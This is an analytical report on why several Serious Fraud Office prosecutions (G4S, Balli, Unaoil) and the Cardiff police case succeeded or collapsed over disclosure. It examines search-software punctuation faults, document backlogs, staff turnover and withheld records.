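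### How much the 1.9 million documents explain

When an MP asked Osofsky how the SFO could have missed the minute in seven years, she replied, "Because we went through 1.9 million documents." Reviewing that many at 60 seconds per document would take one person about 20 years, or three people working full time for the seven years. That is a lot of work, but the SFO evidently managed it well enough to get the minute to three barristers.

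The volume mattered in less direct ways. The SFO needed a team of reviewers, so somebody had to divide the work among them and explain who decided what. Staff had to write many descriptions by hand, which must have encouraged short ones. The case also went on for so long that experienced people left before the end. Altman added that the reviewers were underpaid and that the team was under too much pressure.

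When asked whether the rules were at fault, Altman told the Justice Committee that the rules were good and that the fundamental problem was resources, meaning people as well as money. A lack of resources explains the appointment of the disclosure officer and the failure to replace his deputy. It is a less convincing explanation for the tagging, because the SFO was already paying the reviewers to read the minute, and somebody could have told them in one sentence to set both tags.

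## The G4S case of 2013 to 2023, where searches missed documents and the backlog grew

The SFO ran a second prosecution over the tagging of offenders alongside the Serco case. It concerned G4S, a security company that held similar contracts with the Ministry of Justice and faced very similar allegations. This case never reached a jury. The SFO's searches missed some documents, and others were in a backlog that was still growing nine years after the investigation began. Most of the detail comes from HMCPSI, whose inspectors spent ten weeks on the case files.

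### Two missed trial dates

The SFO began investigating G4S in October 2013. In July 2020 the company entered a deferred prosecution agreement with a £38.5 million penalty. The same month, the SFO charged three former employees, Richard Morris, Mark Preston and James Jardine, with seven counts of fraud each. It alleged that they had given the ministry false information about what the tagging cost G4S. All three pleaded not guilty, and the court set their trial for January 2022.

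The SFO made its first round of disclosure on 26 January 2021, the day it was due. The defence statements arrived around 1 June, six weeks late, and included many new search terms and requests for material. The extra searches would add nearly a year to the work, so in October the judge postponed the trial to 9 January 2023 and told the SFO to finish disclosure by 8 September 2022.

The SFO then put most of one of its three casework divisions on the case, paused the division's other work and hired an outside company, Anexsys, to help read the documents. It still missed the September deadline, but kept saying until December that it would be ready for the trial. At a hearing on 14 and 15 December, it admitted that it would not be ready.

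On 10 March 2023 the SFO offered no evidence because it considered that the case was no longer in the public interest. It had concluded that disclosure would take many more months and a lot more staff, and that by any future trial the defendants, all of good character, would have been under investigation or prosecution for over ten years. The defendants had applied to have the case stopped because of the disclosure failures, and a judge was due to hear their application ten days later.

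HMCPSI concluded that the delay in disclosure was the main reason the case never came to trial. It found no single cause for the delay. The team had worked hard and, at least in the later stages, had plenty of staff.

### A full stop after a surname

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) held several million documents for this case in Autonomy Introspect, review software it had used since 2009. In a 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, the SFO said its version of Autonomy treated six characters as letters: the full stop, the colon, the forward slash, and the @, % and £ signs. A search for a word alone therefore missed any instance with one of these characters directly next to it. For example, a search for "bribe" would miss a document in which the word appeared only at the end of a sentence.

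To avoid this, the person searching had to add the punctuation or use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for other characters. An asterisk stood for any number of characters, including none. A question mark stood for any single character except a colon. The table applies these rules to an invented surname, Penn.

| Text in the document | Search for "Penn" | Search for "Penn?" | Search for "Penn*" |
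|---|---|---|---|
| I cleared this with Penn yesterday | found | missed | found |
| I cleared this with Penn. | missed | found | found |
| Penn: I have no objection | missed | missed | found |
| It won't cost us a penny | not selected | selected by mistake | selected by mistake |

The asterisk finds every mention of Penn, but it also selects documents about pennies and Pennsylvania, which someone then has to read. A team trying to reduce the reading would have some reason to leave the asterisk out. The third row matters because minutes and transcripts often put a colon after the speaker's name. An email address such as penn@example.com would not match the surname either.

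One unaffected mention of a search term was enough to select a document, so the fault mainly affected short documents. Suppose one in ten mentions of a name has an affected character next to it. If the chances are independent, a search for the name misses 10 per cent of the documents that mention it once, but only 0.1 per cent of those that mention it three times. The search is therefore much more likely to miss a one-line email saying who approved something than a long report. Another search term might still have selected the email, which is why the SFO encouraged its teams to use overlapping terms.

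Until mid-2022, nobody had run any of the G4S search terms in a form that allowed for the punctuation. In September 2022 the judge found "flaws" in the terms and ordered the SFO to run them again.

### Why nobody noticed for two years

The SFO's internal guidance explained the punctuation rule and the wildcards. HMCPSI found that some people who needed to know the rule did not, and that those who did had not realised it could cause this kind of problem. Nobody challenged the search terms when the team wrote and ran them in 2020.

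The results didn't reveal the fault, because a search for a surname in several million documents returns a long list whether or not it works properly. The defence couldn't easily have spotted the problem either. In September 2020 the SFO had sent them its search terms in a disclosure management document, which described how it was searching and reviewing the material. But a lawyer who sees a surname on a list of search terms has no reason to suspect that the software will miss the name when a full stop follows it. HMCPSI thought the document could have explained the search method better.

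Someone could have exposed the fault by searching for a name, then for the same name followed by a full stop, and checking whether the second search returned documents that the first had missed. Anyone who doubted the software could have run this test in a few minutes, without knowing the guidance.

HMCPSI attributed the fault to people who did not know or understand the guidance, and stressed that the software had worked as designed. But the design seems partly at fault, because it required every user to remember an exception for one of the most common characters in written English. A second SFO team, on an unrelated case, was also unaware of the rule, so the guidance had probably not reached the people who needed it. In another reply in 2025, the SFO said it had learned by October 2022 that the problem went beyond one case. As late as 2023, HMCPSI's interviews indicated that some staff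 doing a disclosure officer's work had not read the SFO's operational handbook.

### The SFO's own files

The SFO reran the searches before the second trial date, but its final estimate failed because of documents that had been in its offices all along.

An investigating agency must schedule its own relevant papers as well as those it seizes, including emails between investigators and notes of meetings with the company. The G4S team kept these on a shared case drive, which was originally also used for the Serco investigation. Under its sensible 2019 strategy, staff would sort the emails into five categories, list each category with its quantity and an outline of its contents, and give any disclosable item its own entry.

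The January 2021 schedule instead had two entries for all the SFO's internal material, the entire case drive (with a list of its subfolders) and the team's shared inbox. A whole case drive is far too varied for block listing. The team had marked both entries as not disclosable. HMCPSI found it hard to understand how the team could have made that assessment, since the SFO later disclosed a considerable amount from the drive, and concluded that the team had probably run out of time.

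Staff knew they needed to do the schedule properly and started on it more than once, but each time something more urgent came up. The drive kept growing as the team wrote more emails and filed more notes. If they added 2,000 files a month, there would have been 46,000 more to examine by December 2022. A larger team also tends to write more emails, so adding staff to catch up would have added to the backlog too.

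The drive held the papers on the deferred prosecution agreement with G4S, and some of these met the disclosure test. The SFO made a separate schedule of them in January 2022 but did not disclose them until that December. The trial was due to start on 9 January 2023, but by then the SFO could not finish reviewing them, along with other material connected to the application to stop the case, before 20 January.

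So the SFO missed the trial date partly because of papers it had never needed to search for, a problem that the volume of material does little to explain. That problem and the punctuation fault made each other worse. The fault used up time that the team badly needed in the autumn of 2022, and HMCPSI reports that the reruns kept the SFO from ever completing its first stage of disclosure.

### From 27,350 items to over 62,000

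The SFO's schedules of unused material listed 27,350 documents in January 2021 and more than 62,000 by the end of the case. Reading and describing the additional 34,650 at five minutes each would take one person about 2,900 hours, or less than two years, which is manageable for a division of the SFO. Most of the work must therefore have been reading the much larger number of search results from which these documents came.

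Much of the growth was predictable. The team had kept the first round of disclosure narrow by limiting its search terms and by treating whole categories as irrelevant, such as papers on G4S's bid for a further tagging contract. HMCPSI accepted that this approach was legitimate, but the approach left a great deal to do once the defence had set out its case. The team could have scheduled work on the case drive between January and June 2021, which was a relatively quiet period, but managers moved its core members to another investigation for part of that time.

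The defence might have reduced the problem by responding sooner. When the SFO sent out its search terms in September 2020, it invited the defendants to suggest others, and none did so until the statements of June 2021. But the court had given them until April 2021, the SFO had agreed to that timetable, and the judge did not criticise them for waiting. HMCPSI contrast this with the Balli case, in which the SFO pressed the defence for its views early on.

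A smaller part of the backlog came from legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The SFO must keep documents that may be privileged away from the case team until an independent lawyer has reviewed them. The lawyer then releases those that are not privileged. In December 2022 the G4S team realised that it had overlooked more than 4,000 documents released in this way.

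One person could read 4,000 documents in about 67 hours at a minute each, but the team overlooked them because nobody was keeping count. The number of documents that go into quarantine should equal the number still there plus the number returned, and the case team should be able to show that it has reviewed every returned document. In 2024 HMCPSI described the quarantine process as sound. But according to Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials*, an oversight body has since called the lack of a reliable way to track privileged communications a "significant risk" to the SFO's cases.

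### Ten disclosure officers and no log for 2021

Five people led the case team as case controller during the case. One change of controller was due to serious illness, but HMCPSI thought others were avoidable. The SFO also made ten appointments to the role of disclosure officer, five of them after the charges. According to HMCPSI, a newcomer needed weeks if not months to learn a case like this. If each of the five later appointees needed two months, they would have spent ten of the 32 months between charge and collapse catching up, although some may have known the case already. The team also lost 17 document reviewers between August and October 2022, just as the disclosure deadline passed.

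The newcomers also had poor records to work from. The team never updated its disclosure strategy after 2019, even when the SFO made its agreement with the company. It was also supposed to log its main disclosure decisions with reasons, but the log has no entries for 2021. That year, the team listed the whole case drive as one item, decided that the papers on the agreement were not disclosable, and first responded to the defence statements.

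In December 2022 the SFO therefore could not tell the court why it had held the papers back. The people who might have remembered were no longer available, and HMCPSI could not establish the reasons either. The missing record in the Allan case was one officer's note of a search, whereas here an entire team had left a year out of its records. Several of its members knew about the gap and meant to fill it later.

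### Monthly reports from the people being checked

The G4S case had some of the closest senior supervision of any SFO case, but this did not reveal its fundamental problems. It was a top priority after the Serco trial collapsed, and senior managers received monthly reports on it throughout 2022. The SFO's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, also met the case controller regularly.

HMCPSI judged the case team's reports "unduly optimistic". The team kept giving assurances that disclosure was on track, although work on a large amount of privileged material and the scheduling of the case drive were bound to be unfinished at the September deadline. Managers mainly asked whether the case would be ready, what the risks were and whether the team needed more people. They did not check the work, and the barristers did not alert them to the problems. The inspectors also thought the reporting line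 caused confusion, because the controller answered to the general counsel rather than to the head of the division.

Nearly everyone HMCPSI interviewed at the SFO agreed that it had an "optimism bias". Teams that had spent years on a case tended to be too sure of winning it. Some staff also believed that senior managers only wanted good news and would see dropping a charged case as a failure. HMCPSI thought this was too simple, because managers did often agree to stop cases. But senior leaders accepted that some of their decisions may have contributed to the belief. In 2022 they paused most of a division's work to save the G4S case, which probably made staff less willing to tell them that it was failing.

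The reports may have been honest. A hard-working team can easily misjudge a backlog if it looks only at how much it has done. Suppose 50,000 documents are waiting and the team reads 5,000 a week, so it seems to need ten weeks. If new searches and defence requests add 4,000 documents a week, the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 a week, and the team needs 50 weeks. A manager would be impressed that staff had read 20,000 documents in a month, but would start to worry about the trial date on seeing that another 16,000 had arrived.

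Managers could have asked each month how many documents were waiting, how many had been read and how many had been added. But the case team would have supplied these figures, so they would have left out anything the team had forgotten, such as the 4,000 documents released from quarantine. To find such omissions, someone from outside the team would have had to compare the case drive with the schedule, which would not have taken long with only two entries to compare. HMCPSI thought an independent review of disclosure, carried out after the Serco collapse, would probably have found the problems in time, and it recommended such reviews for future cases.

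### Sixty-six old convictions

If two teams had misunderstood Autonomy, others might have too, and some of their cases had ended in convictions. Wagstaff, the SFO's interim director of legal services, announced in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* in February 2025 that the agency was looking back at its cases that had used Autonomy. By then the SFO had known for more than two years that the problem affected more than one case.

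The review has up to three stages. First, a reviewer looks for documents from the time showing how the team built its searches. If these don't settle whether the team allowed for punctuation, the reviewer looks for other records and talks to staff who are still at the SFO. If that is still unclear, or the team did not know the rule, a senior lawyer decides whether to rerun some searches and whether the results cast doubt on the conviction.

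By about June 2025, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had rerun searches in four cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. The corrected searches found 23,648 additional items, an average of about 5,900 per case. The SFO said that none of them cast doubt on a conviction, and it disclosed none to the defence. It had used "tailored approaches" to review them, so it is unclear whether anyone read them all. At a minute per item, one person would have needed about three months to read them.

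On 12 February 2026, Emma Luxton, the SFO's director of operations, reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that 66 cases with convictions had used Autonomy, that only three still needed review, and that the SFO had found nothing to cast doubt on any conviction.

This is partly reassuring, but the searches may still have missed material the defence should have had. The duty to disclose is narrower after a conviction, when the prosecution must hand over new material that might give arguable grounds that the conviction is unsafe. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) stated that an item which would have met the disclosure test before the trial does not automatically qualify. The 23,648 items could therefore include an email that gave modest support to the defence, and the SFO would not have to tell anyone.

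The strength of the result also depends on how many searches the SFO reran. If the total remained at four, the SFO closed the great majority of the 66 cases without testing whether corrected searches would find anything new. It may have had good reason in many of them, because the old search terms included wildcards or the team had not used search terms for disclosure. But a reviewer could also close a case at the first stage if the records referred to following the written guidance on Autonomy. Such a reference is weak evidence, because the guidance also existed during the G4S case and did not prevent the fault. Rerunning the searches in a random selection of the closed cases would be a more convincing check.

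SFO staff make all the decisions, sometimes with advice from outside barristers. The SFO says the law does not allow it to hand these decisions to anyone else. A convicted defendant who disagrees can go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, but the defendant will not have seen the additional documents.

### A second fault in the same software

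Luxton also disclosed a different problem, which the SFO had discovered in late November 2025. Autonomy had not always properly unpacked container files (files that hold many others, as a zip file does), so some of the contents may never have been available to reviewers. Better search terms would not help, because a search can only find documents that are in the system. Luxton estimated that about 20 cases were affected. By February 2026 the SFO had resolved one, finding no evidence that it had missed anything, and had begun to review the others.

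On the day of that update, the SFO dropped another large prosecution. It had charged three people, including the former chief executive and finance chief of London Mining, over alleged bribes in Sierra Leone. Their trial was due to start in April 2026. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *All defendants acquitted in SFO prosecution of suspected bribery* reports that the court adjourned the trial in December 2025 when disclosure problems arose. The SFO's *London Mining plc* page mentions difficulties in obtaining and reviewing material, delays, and problems with witness evidence, and says there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction.

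Defence lawyers placed more of the blame on the software. Hickman & Rose's *Client Ariel Armon in media following SFO decision to drop charges* claims that processing errors had led the SFO to overlook hundreds of thousands of potentially relevant documents for years. The firm asked who had known about the errors and when, and how many more problems remained undiscovered. It represented one of the defendants and had reason to blame the SFO, but the last question is fair. Hickman & Rose's *Business media* reports that Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a partner at the firm who defended people in both the G4S and London Mining cases, also argued that the SFO's disclosure problems were not solely technological.

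Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* contrasts the London Mining collapse with HMCPSI's assurance in 2024 that the SFO would not overlook bags of evidence. HMCPSI had watched staff log devices and tested the records, and it may well have been right about the bags, but the SFO can log a laptop correctly and still fail to unpack some of the files on it.

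The inspectors had also been reassured that Autonomy's replacement, Axcelerate, does not have the same punctuation rule. But Axcelerate had an encoding error that affected how some words appeared in documents. SFO staff spotted the error, and by February 2025 the SFO had spent some months correcting it. The container fault in Autonomy came to light sixteen years after the SFO adopted the software, by which time almost all its cases had moved to Axcelerate.

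## The Balli case of 2014 to 2022, where 8.5 million files did not stop the trial

HMCPSI inspectors compared the failed G4S prosecution with a successful SFO case, the prosecution of executives at Balli, a group of British companies that traded steel. The SFO held 8.5 million files in the Balli case, against several million in the G4S case. The Balli team also lost disclosure officers, ran short of time and let important documents go out of date, but its trial opened in September 2022 and ended in verdicts.

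### Fake shipments and mixed verdicts

Balli bought steel with short-term bank loans and collapsed in 2013 owing about $500 million to more than 20 banks, according to the SFO's *Serious Fraud Office secures three convictions in $500 million trade finance fraud* (2023). Its executives had obtained loans with false contracts for shipments that did not exist. Balli's own shipping company certified the documents. It was registered in the Cayman Islands and operated solely by fax machine (SFO, 2023).

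The SFO took on the case in May 2014 and kept it secret until September 2016, when it searched several addresses. In March 2020 its director approved charges against five people. Nasser Alaghband, the chief executive, pleaded guilty before the trial. Global Trade Review's *Two Balli Steel executives convicted following US$150mn trade finance fraud* reports that on 2 February 2023 the jury convicted Melis Erda, the group treasurer, and Louise Worsell, who ran the Middle East business. It acquitted David Spriddell, the former finance director. Alaghband's brother Vahid had left the trial in November because of ill health, and the SFO formally ended the case against him in June 2023.

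Disclosure exists to make a trial fair, whatever the verdict, so the acquittal does not mean that disclosure failed. HMCPSI counted the case as a success because it went to trial and produced convictions.

### Asking the defence to object early

One case controller led the Balli team from start to finish. Fifteen months after taking on the case, the SFO appointed a lead disclosure counsel, a barrister who advised on disclosure, and kept the same person for over seven years. This barrister had worked on the case for more than four years by the time of the charges.

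Legal professional privilege was the most difficult early problem. Balli's auditors had handed over about 2.5 million documents and waived any privilege of their own. But the defendants and linked companies separately claimed privilege over the same documents, and the waiver itself faced legal challenges. A late dispute over privilege could have delayed or ended the trial.

The SFO therefore asked for objections before it started. In December 2016 it sent the defendants the search terms it had used to find privileged material and the terms it proposed to add. In March 2017 it promised that nobody would review this material until all parties understood the strategy and the SFO had considered their reasonable comments. In May it asked for comments, by a set deadline, on its plan for translating documents in nine foreign languages, mostly Farsi. In July, nearly three years before the charges,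 it sent out a draft of the whole protocol.

Independent barristers then decided which documents were privileged, and the SFO sent these decisions to the defence in batches as the work went on. Defence lawyers had two chances to change the barristers' minds before having to go to the High Court. The defence made no significant challenge to the process.

Sending decisions to the defence in batches reduces the work needed to correct mistakes. Suppose the barristers misunderstand a rule and have 100,000 documents to review. At a minute per document, redoing the work takes 83 hours if the defence objects after the first 5,000, and nearly 1,700 hours if it sees nothing until the end. In the G4S case, the SFO first shared its search terms after the charges, and the punctuation fault in them emerged about two years later.

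The Balli defendants were less helpful with the search for unused material. The SFO repeatedly asked them to suggest search terms for disclosure, and none did. They had good reason to help with privilege, which protected their own confidential communications, but suggesting terms for disclosure might have revealed their defence. One defence solicitor told HMCPSI that early engagement was "not necessarily the panacea it is made out to be", partly because suspects have a right to silence and may not yet know the case against them.

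So the invitations probably did little to improve the disclosure searches. They mainly protected the SFO from late complaints. HMCPSI wrote approvingly that the SFO had "effectively deprived counsel of any ability to criticise credibly" its process just before the trial. That kept the trial on schedule but would not have helped anyone find a document the searches had missed.

### Reading every hit and describing only some

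The SFO's search terms for relevant material selected over 140,000 documents, less than 2 per cent of the 8.5 million. On the advice of the lead disclosure counsel, the team block-listed most of them. Reviewers still had to read every selected document, but they described one individually, in its own entry on the schedule, only if it met the disclosure test.

Block listing therefore saved the work of describing documents, which takes longer than reading them. At an assumed one minute each, reading 140,000 documents takes about 2,300 hours. If describing each document takes another four minutes, describing them all adds 9,300 hours, or nearly six years' work for one person. If 5 per cent of the documents met the test, describing only those would take about 470 hours.

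The search terms saved far more time than block listing. Reading all 8.5 million files at a minute each would take about 142,000 hours. But reviewers did not read the documents that the terms did not select, whereas block listing did not reduce what they read.

The SFO also gave the defence metadata, which is information about a file such as its sender, recipient and date, and explained in the disclosure management document how to search it. Metadata makes a block much more useful because a finance manager given a block of 11,400 emails, for example, could pick out those the auditors sent in March and ask for them. The metadata covered millions of documents, so the defence could in principle look for files that the SFO's searches had missed. Metadata would not have helped much with a file that had an uninformative name and no clear author.

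One defence barrister complained that the SFO's single description of the entire contents of each device was "clearly inadequate". This resembles the G4S team's entry for its case drive, but the Balli reviewers had taken the disclosable documents out of the block, and the defence could use the metadata to examine the rest. The barrister promised to return to the subject when more schedules arrived, but no significant challenge followed. HMCPSI considered the method proportionate and lawful.

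### Late schedules and reduced checks

Five people served as disclosure officer, and the role caused stress and burnout. The officer for the first round of disclosure was a lawyer who had never prepared a schedule of unused material. Another left as the trial approached, and a replacement who was meant to stay briefly remained for more than nine months. The Balli officers were as new to the job as the one in the Serco case, but they could turn to a case controller and a barrister who knew the case well.

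Recruiting other barristers was hard. Records from August 2020 list seven people appointed to work on disclosure, of whom three left very quickly and two were "not successful". The SFO found more help in 2021 and gave a barrister the new role of disclosure co-ordinator, which included much of the quality assurance.

Even so, the team could not finish everything, and it cut back parts of the quality assurance to get the remaining disclosure out on time. It also did not send the court or the defence an updated disclosure management document in the 16 months before the trial. Four schedules reached the defence after the trial had started. They were a small part of the total, but an important document in one of them could have caused an adjournment.

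### Balli and G4S compared

| Practice | Balli | G4S |
|---|---|---|
| Case controllers | One | Five |
| Lead disclosure counsel | One for over seven years | No equivalent continuity |
| Disclosure officers | Five people | Ten appointments |
| Disclosure strategy document | Never updated | Never updated after 2019 |
| Log of disclosure decisions | Incomplete, but most decisions recorded elsewhere | No entries for 2021, and many decisions recorded nowhere |
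| First request for defence views on search terms | Over three years before charge, about privilege | Two months after charge |
| Main use of block listing | Search hits that people reviewed | A case drive nobody had properly reviewed |
| Senior meeting on disclosure alone, after charge | Yes | No |
| Updates to the disclosure management document | One, then none for 16 months | At least three within a year |
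| Plan for staffing | None | None |

Both teams had a high turnover of disclosure officers, an outdated strategy document and an incomplete log, so these problems alone cannot explain the different outcomes. A staff shortage cannot explain them either, because the SFO gave both cases priority and granted most requests for more people. The G4S team did better in one respect, because it updated the court and the defence about its methods more often.

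Both teams had gaps in their logs, but the gaps may have done more damage in the G4S case. A gap matters little while the person who made the decision can still explain it. The Balli controller and lead disclosure counsel could do that, but key members of the G4S team were no longer available when the court wanted explanations. Good records and stable leadership can partly substitute for each other, but the G4S team had neither by the end.

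The main differences were in leadership, early planning and how soon the defence could challenge the method. The evidence is strongest for leadership, because inspectors could trace particular problems in the G4S case to people leaving. But people can also leave because a case is going badly. That may partly explain why 17 document reviewers left the G4S case in late 2022, although HMCPSI put more emphasis on pay.

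### What two chosen cases can show

The comparison shows that a very large volume of documents is not enough by itself to stop a trial. It cannot show which of the Balli team's practices kept the trial from collapsing.

HMCPSI chose the most recent completed successful case and the most recent completed unsuccessful one, and the Attorney General had asked it to look at G4S. With only one case of each kind, some differences will appear by chance. Suppose twelve practices have no effect on the outcome, and each has an even chance of being present in any case. Each then has a one in four chance of being present only in the successful case, so on average three of the twelve would look like causes of success.

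The inspectors also knew how each case had ended, and a different pair of legal inspectors, each with an outside barrister, examined each one. The Balli trial went ahead despite burnt-out disclosure officers, reduced quality assurance and the lack of a staffing plan. If a judge had stopped it over the four late schedules, a reviewer could easily have blamed those problems.

Other differences were partly outside the SFO's control. The new search terms in the G4S defence statements added nearly a year to the work, whereas the Balli defendants suggested none for disclosure. If they had produced a long list in 2021, the SFO might have missed that trial date too, although a judge might have had less sympathy for the defendants after so many invitations to suggest terms.

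The allegations also differed. Balli's executives had invented shipments, whereas the G4S case concerned what a company had told a ministry about its costs. An invented shipment is probably harder to explain innocently, so fewer documents may have helped the defence. The Balli prosecution also focused on five of about 26 defrauded institutions. The Balli case involved no deferred prosecution agreement, so the team had none of the papers that caused the SFO such trouble with G4S.

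The length of the cases explains less than it seems to. HMCPSI gives six years for Balli and ten for G4S, but Balli lasted nearly nine years from when the SFO took it on to the verdicts, and the whole G4S case lasted almost nine and a half. Both teams had about 30 months between the charges and the trial date, counting to the second trial date for G4S.

The Balli team may also have missed documents without anyone noticing. A disclosure failure can stop a trial only if somebody discovers it in time, as happened in the Serco case. Over 8 million Balli files fell outside the search for relevant material, and people cannot notice that a document is missing if they don't know it exists. When the SFO took on the case, its main review software was still Autonomy, which handled punctuation unusually. Luxton did not name the 66 cases with convictions that had used Autonomy, so it is unclear whether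 Balli was one of them.

Some disclosure failures go undetected in cases that end in conviction. Crosby (2026), in *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material*, reported that the SFO had reviewed past cases and found material it should have given a defendant before trial. The SFO said the material did not undermine the conviction.

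## The Unaoil and Cardiff police cases, whose failures volume does not explain

The Balli trial reached verdicts even though the team held 8.5 million files. Two other prosecutions failed because of a small amount of material that people on the prosecution side knew existed. In the SFO's bribery case against employees of Unaoil and a client company, the Court of Appeal quashed three men's convictions. Prosecutors abandoned *R v Mouncher*, the 2011 trial of former South Wales police officers, when they could not find two documents.

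### A fixer who offered guilty pleas

The Ahsani family ran Unaoil, an oil services group, from Monaco. The SFO alleged that Unaoil's staff had bribed Iraqi officials to win contracts. It charged four men: Ziad Akle and Stephen Whiteley, who worked for Unaoil; Basil Al Jarah, Unaoil's partner in Iraq; and Paul Bond, a sales manager at a client company. The SFO wanted to try the Ahsanis too, but the US authorities had Saman Ahsani extradited from Italy, and he and his brother Cyrus pleaded guilty in the US in March 2019.

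The family had hired David Tinsley, a former US drug enforcement agent who ran an intelligence company. He was not a lawyer, and he objects to being called a fixer. In September 2018 he met Lisa Osofsky, who had been director of the SFO for a month, and after that he dealt mainly with Kevin Davis, the chief investigator. Tinsley offered the Ahsanis' cooperation. He also said he could "bring in" Al Jarah and Akle, meaning get them to plead guilty. He did not act for either man. Both had their own lawyers, and their interests conflicted with the Ahsanis'.

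Al Jarah pleaded guilty in July 2019, and the SFO used his plea at Akle's trial to prove that a conspiracy had existed. If the records of Tinsley's calls showed that he had pressed Al Jarah to plead guilty and that the SFO had encouraged this, Akle's lawyers could ask the judge to exclude the plea, or cross-examine SFO officials on how it came about.

### 219 entries instead of 650 pages

*Independent Review into the Serious Fraud Office's handling of the Unaoil Case* (Calvert-Smith, 2022) found that until Akle's lawyers asked about Tinsley in September 2019, the SFO had used a single entry on its schedule of sensitive material, which the defence does not see, to cover his contacts. Sir David Calvert-Smith, a retired judge and former head of the CPS, carried out the review for the Attorney General.

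The SFO then sent the defence a schedule with 175 entries on 31 October, 25 more entries a week later and another 19 on 17 January 2020, three days before the trial. Some of the last batch were fuller versions of earlier entries. The SFO refused to supply the documents themselves because it thought they did not meet the disclosure test, though the case team and its barristers thought the decision was close. The trial judge, who had seen only the summaries, refused to order more disclosure. The jury convicted Akle in June 2020, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

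In July 2021 the Court of Appeal ordered the SFO to hand over the underlying documents, about 650 pages in all. According to Lord Justice Holroyde's judgment in *R v Akle and Bond* (2021), they differed from the schedule in ways that mattered. The SFO's note of a call on 31 May 2019 ends "won't charge with other matters", which could be read as a promise to Al Jarah. The schedule instead records that Tinsley did not want Al Jarah charged with other matters. In a call on 22 May, an SFO official told Tinsley that she looked forward to hearing if he could make progress, but both versions of the schedule entry left this out. Holroyde accepted that the discrepancies might be innocent errors, but held that the defence was entitled to explore them.

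The court quashed Akle's convictions in December 2021. It called the refusal to provide the documents "a serious failure", found that Akle had not had a fair trial, and declined to order a retrial, partly because the SFO was at fault. It did not suggest that any official had deliberately covered anything up, and it accepted that the trial judge had been entitled to let the prosecution continue. De Jersey and Davies report that the court quashed Bond's convictions in March 2022 and Whiteley's that July. By October 2022 the SFO had paid £2.15 million towards Akle's costs.

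Holroyde found no substantial practical obstacle to giving the defence copies. At two minutes a page, one person could have read all 650 pages in about 22 hours, and copying them would have been less work than writing 219 descriptions. Calvert-Smith found no good reason why the SFO had written near-verbatim summaries of some documents and then withheld the originals. He told the Justice Committee that Tinsley "was not something parked in a 6 million pile of documents".

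### Notes in a locked cabinet

The full extent of the contact emerged only in 2021, largely because Davis had kept poor records. He made no note of about 27 of his contacts with Tinsley, explaining that Tinsley was vague, repeated himself and exaggerated. Holroyde pointed out that this explanation could have helped the defence, because it suggested that Tinsley was the last person the SFO should have allowed to persuade defendants to plead guilty.

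Davis kept the notes he did make in a locked cabinet. When a case controller asked him in January 2019 whether he had a record of every contact, he said he had "appropriate notes". The case team received them only after expressly asking for them in May.

The team asked Davis for material again on 11 July. Five days later he wiped his phone by entering the wrong password too many times, the second time he had done so in a year, and his text messages with Tinsley were lost. Calvert-Smith saw no evidence that he did this deliberately. Anthony Rogers, an inspector who worked on the review, told MPs that SFO staff often had to have their devices reset.

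A better search might find a misplaced email, but no search can find notes of a phone call if nobody took any. If each took ten minutes, Davis could have written the 27 missing notes in less than five hours.

Calvert-Smith told MPs he guessed that investigators like to keep information that may be useful later, and are wary of lawyers who might have to tell the defence about it. Such caution made some sense while Tinsley was offering intelligence for new cases, but not once he began to talk about defendants who were awaiting trial.

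The case team also had to collect records from the director's office. The agreed search terms did not include the names of Tinsley or the American lawyer he worked with.

### Deference to the director

The SFO's own lawyers had foreseen the problem. On 1 October 2018, less than a week after Tinsley's first meeting at the SFO, a case controller asked for a note of the meeting because the SFO might have to disclose it. The head of division made a similar request two days later, and the team repeated its concerns in writing in November. The chief operating officer replied that the intelligence the SFO might gain was worth the risk to the case.

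The lawyers later took Tinsley's calls themselves because they believed he had the director's approval. One case controller "felt powerless in view of the pressure from above". Calvert-Smith told MPs that the team had handled disclosure about Tinsley very cautiously to avoid embarrassing "the boss", which had slowed it down. He added that junior staff often assume they know what a boss wants without any evidence. Osofsky told Calvert-Smith that she had expected Davis to keep the team informed. She was shown the draft schedule, which was very unusual, but there is no suggestion that she asked for changes.

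The influence of embarrassment on the decision to withhold the documents is harder to judge. One lawyer on the team admitted not wanting to "air the SFO's dirty laundry", but insisted that the SFO would have disclosed any email that met the disclosure test. The lawyer had also argued for franker schedule entries than the leading barrister suggested. The barristers advised that the documents did not meet the test, so at least part of the failure was a misjudgement.

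The team also said the delay was because a US court had kept the Ahsanis' guilty pleas secret until August 2019. But in September the SFO told the defence about the pleas in a disclosure management document and still did not mention Tinsley.

### What more reviewers could have done for the Unaoil case

The Unaoil team also had far too much to read. In spring 2019 its searches had left about 426,000 documents to review, nearly half of them in quarantine because they might be legally privileged. At a minute each, one person working full time would have needed more than four years to review them. Another 1.3 million documents had been waiting for processing since December 2017. The SFO had already asked for an eight-month postponement of the trial, partly because of this backlog.

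With more reviewers, the lawyers could probably have scheduled the Tinsley records in the spring and made fewer mistakes in the summaries. When the defence applied in January 2020 to have the case stopped, they might also have reconsidered withholding the documents, which one of them said they were too busy to do. Calvert-Smith thought understaffing was partly responsible for the "drip feed" of disclosure.

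However, extra reviewers could not have read notes in Davis's cabinet, or read about calls he never noted. Withholding the 650 pages saved nobody any reading, because someone had to read them to write the schedule.

### Two missing documents in the Cardiff case

In 1990 a jury convicted three innocent men of murdering Lynette White in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1992, and in 2003 DNA evidence led police to the real murderer. Prosecutors later charged 13 police officers and two civilians over the evidence used against the three men. The first trial, of eight officers and both civilians, opened in July 2011. A senior detective, Christopher Coutts, had said, "The only way this case will fail is through disclosure."

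On 28 November, after months of disputes about disclosure, the judge ordered the prosecution to produce one class of registered documents to test whether it was handling disclosure properly. The order worked much like a quality assurance sample. Two documents, D7447 and D7448, were missing. Overnight, someone found a note of a 2010 conversation between two police officers, which seemed to confirm that the senior investigating officer had ordered the destruction of the documents. On 1 December the prosecution offered no further evidence, and the officers in both the current and the planned trial were acquitted.

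On 17 January 2012 the senior investigating officer found the documents in his own office. Richard Horwell, a barrister who later investigated for the Home Secretary, concluded in *Mouncher Investigation Report* (2017) that the officer had not ordered anything destroyed and that nobody had acted in bad faith.

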